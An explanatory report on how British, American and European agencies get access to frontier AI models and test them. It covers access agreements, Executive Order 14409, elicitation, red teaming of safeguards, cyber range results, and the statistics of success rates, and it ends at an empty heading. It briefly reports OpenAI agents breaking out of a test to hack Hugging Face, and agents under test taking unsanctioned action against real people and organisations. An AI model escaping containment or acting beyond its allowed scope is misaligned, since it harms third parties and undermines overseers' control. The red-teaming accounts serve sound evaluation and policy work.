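# Government testing of frontier AI models and whether it benefits the companies tested

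## The agencies that test AI models and what they were set up to do

Several governments employ specialists to test the most capable AI models, often before their public release. The testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in companies' safeguards against misuse. Britain opened the first agency to do this in November 2023, and the United States followed soon after. Both agencies test models by agreement with the companies, and as of late 2026 neither can keep a model off the market.

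Governments began this work because they know much less about the models than the companies do. A developer's staff see the training data, the early versions, the results of internal tests and how the model behaves before anyone restricts it. Customers, journalists and ministers see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. The company also decides which tests to run on its own product and has a financial interest in the results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, described a US industry that the government has largely trusted to police itself. In September 2026 President Trump had asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check compliance. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's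 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, lists the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

### What the testers test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable in existence at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so the boundary moves as models improve. In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute picked systems that seemed likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general-purpose abilities, using training compute as a rough guide. The institute acknowledged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk.

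An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, its weak points and the effects it might have. Some evaluations are sets of questions with a marking scheme. Others give the model tools and score it on whether it finds an item hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts try to make the model do something it should not.

Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop people misusing a model. They complicate testing because a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the knowledge, and a user who gets round the refusal will obtain it. Testers therefore want to measure the model's underlying ability separately from the strength of its safeguards. The US centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, said in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*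 (5 May 2026) that developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. At that stage the company can still fix a fault, add a filter or hold the model back. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Testing continues after release because a new tool or an update can change what a model can do.

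### From safety to security

The UK institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. Its stated mission was to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier AI systems are. In its first year it worked on four subjects: misuse, chiefly in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks; effects on individuals and society, including psychological manipulation; systems that act on their own; and the strength of safeguards. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

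The new name suggests a narrower job than the institute went on to do, and the change seems to have affected its emphasis more than its programme. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), which accompanied the institute's first public overview of two years of testing, still lists autonomous behaviour and human influence alongside cyber security, biology and chemistry. It also describes close work with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies, but the institute had already named national security expertise as a particular strength of state testers before it changed its name.

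Ministers now treat the institute as a scientific adviser as well as a laboratory. In September 2026 the AI minister's statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), cited the institute's finding that, from late 2024 onwards, the cyber tasks that leading models could dependably finish had become twice as long every five months. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Loss of control was a central worry of the people who first called this field AI safety, so that concern has survived the change of name. The institute developed as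 a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham merged with the business department in July 2026, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported.

The Biden administration founded the US centre within the Commerce Department as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as the US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains.

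The 2025 change was more significant. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Observers disagreed over how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation, and found it somewhat contradictory to promise national security standards that would not limit anyone. FedScoop thought the centre's main role looked largely unchanged.

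FedScoop's reading has held up reasonably well on testing. The centre still evaluates American companies' models under voluntary agreements, focusing on what its mandate calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the 2025 mandate also directs it to serve as industry's main point of contact in the federal government, assess rival countries' AI systems, and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. After the latest renaming, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

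The centre that examines American companies' models also has instructions to help those companies abroad, which gives it a stake in their success. That need not corrupt its test results, and a tester on good terms with industry may see more models. The UK institute has a milder version of this tension because it describes independent evaluators as both a check on companies' claims and a "constructive partner" to developers.

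### Other countries and the international network

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which gives it legal powers that the British and American testers lack. Japan opened an AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a public agency for information technology. Later that year, Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count bodies similar to the UK institute in ten other countries and note that Britain often helped set them up.

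Many of these bodies meet in a network that governments founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the AI Security Institute (2026), its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. The founding statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, committed the members to technical cooperation on safety research, testing and guidance. Two institutes that test the same model with different prompts and tools can get different scores, and without shared methods nobody can tell whether the model or the test caused the difference.

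The network also dropped the word "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that, after talks in San Diego in December 2025, it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the change as a move towards rigorous and comparable methods and away from a narrower concern with institutional safety frameworks. In 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, to discuss the science of evaluation. The network gives institutes a place to compare methods, but it has no authority over any company. Britain and the United States also work together directly. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up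 national defences against growing AI risks* reported that the UK institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with leading developers and the US government.

Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. They found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how AI systems are deployed. The assessment relies on what governments publish, so it may miss classified capacity.

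### Measuring, writing standards and permitting sale

Government oversight of AI models can involve three different jobs: measuring what a model can do, writing rules or recommended methods that apply to every developer, and deciding whether a company may sell a model. The last requires legal authority over the company. News reports often blur these jobs by calling the agencies that test models watchdogs or regulators.

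The UK institute and the US centre mainly do measurement. In the United States, standards are mainly handled by NIST, which publishes guidelines and helps industry write its own standards. The US centre contributes to that work, so measurement and standard-writing are closely linked there, but companies are not legally required to follow the standards.

Neither country has given any agency a general power to decide whether a frontier model may go on sale. The Commons committee says the UK institute "is not a regulator" and lists the lack of power to restrict or halt a release as another of its ten gaps. Britain's existing regulators oversee particular uses of AI. A medical regulator can act against an AI product that diagnoses patients, but no regulator is responsible for the general-purpose model underneath it. This could change. In October, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign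 AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported on a proposed clause that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems. The European AI Office comes closest among the bodies in the network to combining measurement with enforcement.

In some older industries, one agency both evaluates products and regulates them. The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further with medical devices. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) describes how the FDA reviews evidence before a device reaches the market and can later order a recall, require new labelling or withdraw its authorisation. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. Rost judges such arrangements by three conditions for accountability, taken from the political scientist Mark Bovens: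 outsiders can observe what the company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The FDA meets all three conditions, while a voluntary test contributes mainly to the first. The UK institute can tell a developer that its safeguards are weak, but it has no formal means of stopping the developer from releasing the model anyway.

In its account of its first year, the UK institute said the science was too young for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a given system is safe. A company whose model has been tested can truthfully say that government scientists examined the model, but not that they approved it.

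A company may still benefit from being tested. The argument is that buyers, investors and the public will more readily believe a developer's safety claims once a government laboratory has checked them, and that a tested company will better understand what the law expects of it. How far this is true depends on four conditions. The testers need access to the model early enough, and in a form that shows what it can really do. Their tests must be sound, because weak tests find little and give people false reassurance. The developer has to use the findings to fix faults, or a government has to use them to act on dangers. The testers must also be competent and independent enough for outsiders to trust their findings over the company's own claims.

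## How governments get access to models before release

The British and American agencies test models by agreement with developers, so they see an unreleased model only if its developer chooses to show it. In early December 2026, their access still depended on memoranda, working relationships and the companies' willingness to continue. The European Commission, by contrast, has a legal right to examine models.

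### What a company agrees to

The American arrangements began in August 2024, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, each signed an agreement with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that the institute was to receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. It also notes that the agreements did not provide for telling the public about the testing and did not include other frontier developers.

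In May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. This brought the number of participating developers to five, not including Meta. A memorandum of understanding records what each side intends to do and usually gives neither a right to sue. NIST said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

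Once an agreement is in place, the company still has to settle what the testers will get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper draws on published evaluation reports covering both private and government evaluators.

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send the model questions and tasks and read its answers, sometimes including the reasoning it writes out first. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can examine everything inside the model and retrain it. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, though this can include a version that refuses nothing, or one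 with the company's filters switched off, like those the US centre often receives. But if testers with only black-box access fail to bring out a dangerous ability, it is hard to be confident that the model lacks it.

Testers can use information about the training data, the company's own test results, its deployment plans and the design of its safeguards to check the company's claims and test for problems the company did not look for. Developers have reason to withhold some of this information, since a leak could help a competitor copy the model or an attacker bypass its filters.

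Time is often the tightest limit. In 2025 the UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 working days. A few days may be enough to run existing tests, but designing a new test for an unfamiliar ability, or repeating one that went wrong, takes longer. Testing also takes up the developer's staff time, because somebody has to set up the access, answer questions and deal with security.

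Testers can do much of this work remotely, using an application programming interface (API) to reach the model while it stays on the developer's computers. The American agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters when a test draws on secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hacking methods. Specialists from other parts of the government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts the centre convenes from several agencies.

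Both sides have secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues think that protections standard in other industries would work for model access too, such as nondisclosure agreements, accounts that expire and logs of who opened which file. The public learns little about the terms of access. NIST's announcement of the May agreements, for example, gives no minimum period of access and no procedure for resolving disagreements between the centre and a company.

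A developer that refuses a test breaks no law, and the centre cannot fine it. Refusing could still be risky, because the US government has other powers over AI companies. In June 2026 it put export controls on two Anthropic models, which effectively took them off the market for a time, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies will presumably consider this when deciding whether to cooperate with a voluntary test.

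### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft had reportedly asked developers to share their models for up to 90 days before release. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the White House pulled that draft on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried it would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals, and the final order cut the period to 30 days.

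Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) created a second route for models to reach the government. Security agencies mostly control it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the lead. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST, although its testing centre already had agreements with five developers.

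The agencies use a classified benchmark to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations, and they set the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, which also hacks foreign systems, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" to get the model early, with the aim of strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

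Under the order, the 30 days end when the company releases the model to trusted partners, who get it before the public does. A government review could therefore begin well over a month before ordinary customers can use the model. News reports, however, often describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

The section's final clause rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Developers can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It expects developers that take part to cooperate more closely with security agencies but also to face more probing questions about their models' design and training data.

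The threshold's focus on cyber capability leaves another gap. The Commerce Department's centre also looks at biological and chemical risks, but a model that was unusually good at biology and mediocre at hacking would not meet the order's test. Keeping the benchmark secret has a reasonable purpose, since adversaries could learn from a published test what the government fears, and developers could train for it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly.

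### The framework that the White House kept private

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and a White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classified the benchmark but not the framework. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

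Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies reviewed the document at the White House the next day. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that they could not scan or photograph it and that companies were largely relying on memory. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the document.

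Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from unnamed people who attended meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account, describing covered models as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model.

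The government would keep the models in high-security environments and log access in detail. Officials from several agencies would take part in each review. Access by "employees" would be limited during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a notable restriction, because companies often use their models internally for some time before release. The word could also refer to government employees.

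Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The results of testing a nearly finished model apply to what customers will use. But a developer that learns of a serious problem a month before launch has fewer ways to deal with it. It can add a filter or postpone the release, while retraining may take too long.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials reportedly added that nothing in it should restrict such models after their release. The omission is odd because testing before release matters more for open models. A company can withdraw a closed model or tighten its safeguards later, but it cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and their developers might well have ignored an American voluntary scheme, but the framework could have covered American open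 models.

Critics objected to the arrangement for different reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies have seen it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill for civilian oversight of frontier AI, objected to burying the subject in the national security apparatus.

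The government's behaviour that summer gives Thierer's complaint some support. In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for the lists of partners they gave early access to. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Developers don't formally need a licence, but one that has seen the government take a rival's models off the market may treat a request much like an order.

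### The US request to test first

Britain's voluntary arrangement with AI companies seemed secure in the summer of 2026. On 8 July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the UK institute their recent core models before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026).

On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge of Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that the policy applied to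 every new frontier model, "because they're American companies", and was meant to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

The security argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, a government will want to repair its own systems before the model becomes widely available. But a small team of testers in an allied government seems unlikely to endanger those systems in the meantime.

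Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had announced as available only to a set of American organisations. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to work with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. It is hard to tell from outside whether the company or the White House deserves more of the blame.

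On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately answered questions from Reuters. The Cabinet Office said that month that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, which suggests that access resumed for at least some of them.

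In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute's way of working as under threat because it depends on the labs' goodwill. The September episode suggests that it also depends on the goodwill of the US government. All the companies involved had been cooperating with Britain only weeks earlier. The White House was able to interrupt that cooperation without a legal order, and Britain had no law it could use in response.

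A rule that the United States tests first could keep British testers from examining a model before release, even if it isn't meant to exclude them. If the American review takes the full 30 days and the company wants to launch straight afterwards, the UK institute has to test at the same time as the Americans or wait until after release.

### The European Commission's right to evaluate

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can do so to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if the company's documents are not enough to establish this, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts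 to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers are much stronger than those of the British or American testers, but they may take effect later in a model's life. The Act governs models that companies place on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has no right to access an unfinished model that is not yet on the EU market.

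The EU relies largely on a voluntary code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for testing before release. Companies that sign it promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which under the code can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. To make those terms concrete, Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access with minimal information for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information when the decision to release depends on the result. Their interpretation does not bind the European Commission or the companies.

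The UK institute has no legal powers, but it may well see some models earlier than the European Commission does. The Commission's advantage is that neither a company nor the White House can simply end its access to a model on sale in Europe.

### Whether Britain should compel access

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that July. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. No such law followed, and by July 2026 Narayan was defending the voluntary system, while accepting that legislation might eventually form part of the government's approach.

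Pressure grew again that summer after OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October the business committee opened its own inquiry. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

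That inquiry's report, published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention.

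On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to open advanced models to independent researchers before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. The next day Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law requiring independent tests. He argued that most frontier development happens in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology it needs to defend itself if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

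Reynolds has a point about leverage, since the Commons committee itself accepts that most of the leading developers are beyond British jurisdiction. In practice Parliament could set conditions only on selling a model in Britain, and a company that disliked them could launch there late or not at all. That would hurt businesses well outside the technology industry, because British firms mostly get advanced AI through foreign software subscriptions and cloud services.

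But the objection is stronger against some laws than others. Reynolds was talking about laws meant to slow AI development, and requiring companies to let the institute test their models need not slow it much. The largest American developers already hand over models voluntarily, and the institute has sometimes had to finish testing within a week. A company probably would not give up its British customers to avoid a test it already takes. The threat to leave is more believable if the law also lets ministers block a release or requires companies to reveal secrets they now keep from testers. Europe may eventually provide evidence of whether companies would leave, although the Commission's powers are only a few months old and the EU is a much harder market to abandon than Britain.

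The events of September weaken both sides' arguments. Britain had no law requiring testing at the time, and its testers still lost access, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee cooperation. But a law would probably not have helped. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a testing requirement for models sold in Britain would not have covered it. A broader requirement would have put the company under conflicting demands from two governments, and it would very likely have obeyed the American one.

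Compulsory access would therefore be most useful in less dramatic cases. It would give the government access to models from a developer that refuses to cooperate but wants British customers, and it could guarantee minimum terms, such as two or three weeks with a version that has its safeguards removed. Its drafters would have to decide whether the duty covers only the underlying model or also the agents that companies build from it, which can have internet access, passwords and permission to run software. They would also need to specify what happens after a bad result, since a right to test a model doesn't include the power to stop its release.

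The British government prefers an international agreement. It hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to agree a Manchester Compact on AI safety, with common technical standards and independent verification. An agreement that included the United States would address Reynolds's objection, because companies would gain little by avoiding Britain. But it would take time to negotiate, and if the length of the cyber tasks models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow roughly fivefold during a year of talks.

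Burnham has kept open the option of acting before those talks finish. Some officials seem to have prepared for that with the proposed inspection clause that Smith reported in October. Reynolds rejected a general testing requirement, but that does not necessarily rule out such a clause. Ministers could hold the power in reserve and use it only if a developer or a foreign government cuts off the access that Britain now gets by asking.

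## How a government test is run and what its results show

Once the UK institute has access to a model, its testers have to turn a broad worry, such as whether the model could help someone attack a company, into tasks they can score. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes a test of whether Anthropic's model could take over a company's computer network without human help.

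### From a worry to a score

Testing starts with risk modelling, in which testers map the steps that lead from a model's abilities to real harm. An attacker who wants to take over a network, for example, has to explore it, move from one computer to the next and gain more control. Testers also have to decide who the attacker is. The AI Security Institute suggests that testers worried about inexperienced criminals use prompts like the ones such people write, perhaps taken from recorded conversations. A well-funded group would give the model better instructions and tools, so testers studying that threat have to do the same. The institute said in October 2024 that it eventually wanted to decide beforehand which scores would cross a danger threshold. That would make it harder to explain away a worrying score.

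The institute uses two kinds of task to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Narrow tasks test a single skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code, and the model succeeds if it finds a "flag", a string of characters hidden in the target system. The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must carry out a long series of steps. The Mythos Preview test used a range called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it.

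Biology is harder to test this way, since nobody can safely ask a model for a weapon and check whether it works. Testers use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory technique or instructions for related experiments, and then have to show that the results predict what would happen in practice. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, researchers tested some of the AI-written instructions in a laboratory. The institute also found that the odds of writing feasible instructions for a virus experiment were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

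The institute prepares most of this before it gets the model. It writes down its methods, scoring rules and the kinds of claim it expects to make, and its research directors and outside advisers review the plan. This practice, called preregistration, saves time when a company is about to launch and discourages testers from picking whichever analysis produces the most striking result.

Once they have access, testers try to get the model to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation. They experiment with prompts and settings, and they build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model run programs, manage files and keep working over many steps. They may also train the model further on the subject of the test. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks on elicitation and raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. Testers tune on separate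 practice tasks, because tuning on the test itself would make the model look more capable than it is.

The model then works until it succeeds or uses up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview had 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts at The Last Ones. It took over the whole network three times and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

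Cyber tasks are easy to mark because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Open-ended biology answers need a marking guide, which experts write and another AI model applies. The institute checks the AI marker's scores against those of human experts. For comparison, experts, mostly with doctorates, scored 38 per cent on the institute's biology questions and 48 per cent on its chemistry questions, so a model that gets half of them right outscores the experts.

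The institute's 2024 plan had three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, the testers spend another week or two exploring it by hand. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert red teaming and sometimes studies with human volunteers. The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is enough time for little beyond the automated tests. The testers write up their results for the developer and the government, and any public version leaves out the details of the riskiest tasks.

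### Why testers want the safeguards off

Refusals can hide a model's knowledge, so testers ask the company for both the version it will release and one that tries to help with every request. They also ask to be able to switch filters on and off. The AI Security Institute explained this practice after an incident in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute had turned off the developers' cyber filters. It had also turned on internet access, because a human attacker would have it. It noted that the public does not get models in this form.

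AISI tests the safeguards separately. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long it takes them to get answers that the model should refuse to give. They needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one leading system, and more than seven hours with another released six months later. That is a big improvement, but AISI reported that its experts had eventually succeeded against every system they tested. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

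A test with the safeguards off therefore gives a fair idea of what a determined expert could get out of a model, and the safeguard test gives an idea of how hard that expert would have to work. The product released to customers differs from the version tested. It may refuse a request that the test version carried out, and the company may notice the attempt and close the account. It can also be more capable than the test version if the company later connects it to new tools or a customer spends more on computing than the testers did.

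### What the tests have found

The *Trends Report* covered more than 30 models over two years, and testers generally ran each task ten times per model. In early 2024, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks, which require less than a year of experience. By late 2025, the best models completed 50 per cent on average. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

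Models passed those levels within months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which it did in three of ten attempts.

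In July the British and American testers jointly examined Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and finished the range once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers also used a public test based on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had disabled the American models' safeguards, so the results compare underlying ability. Someone using the public versions might well have got more hacking help from Kimi K3 than from the American models, because Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

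The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. It has no active defenders, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route through it. In April the institute said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It has since built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives results for Zero Energy, the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. Both models, made by OpenAI, solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

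That answers much of the objection that models only follow paths left for them, but it doesn't show that they can break into any target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a test by the private security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones.

### How much a percentage proves

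Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or 64 per cent. An attacker can often afford 20 attempts, so a low success rate is less comforting than it looks. The calculation does depend on independence, though. The 5 per cent might be an average over 20 tasks, one of which the model always solves and 19 of which it never does. Repeated attempts would then add nothing, and testers need the results for each task to tell the difference. In a real network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

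People also tend to read too much into a clean result. Say that testers run a task 100 times and the model never succeeds. The highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05,

which is about 3 per cent. An attacker with a 3 per cent chance each time would have a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. For large numbers of runs, a good shortcut is to divide three by the number of runs, so testers would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent. After ten clean runs, the limit is still about 26 per cent.

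Testers typically give a model ten attempts at a cyber range, and so few attempts make it hard to rank models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones three times in ten, and the newer Mythos Preview solved it six times in ten. The standard 95 per cent confidence intervals for their success rates run from about 7 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.5 and from about 26 to 88 per cent for Mythos Preview. These intervals overlap so much that testers cannot tell from the solve counts alone which model was better. Testers can get more information from the same runs by counting the steps each model completed.

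More runs would help too, but long ones are expensive. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that stops running each task once its results have settled and continues with the rest.

### Too little effort, too little time and outgrown tests

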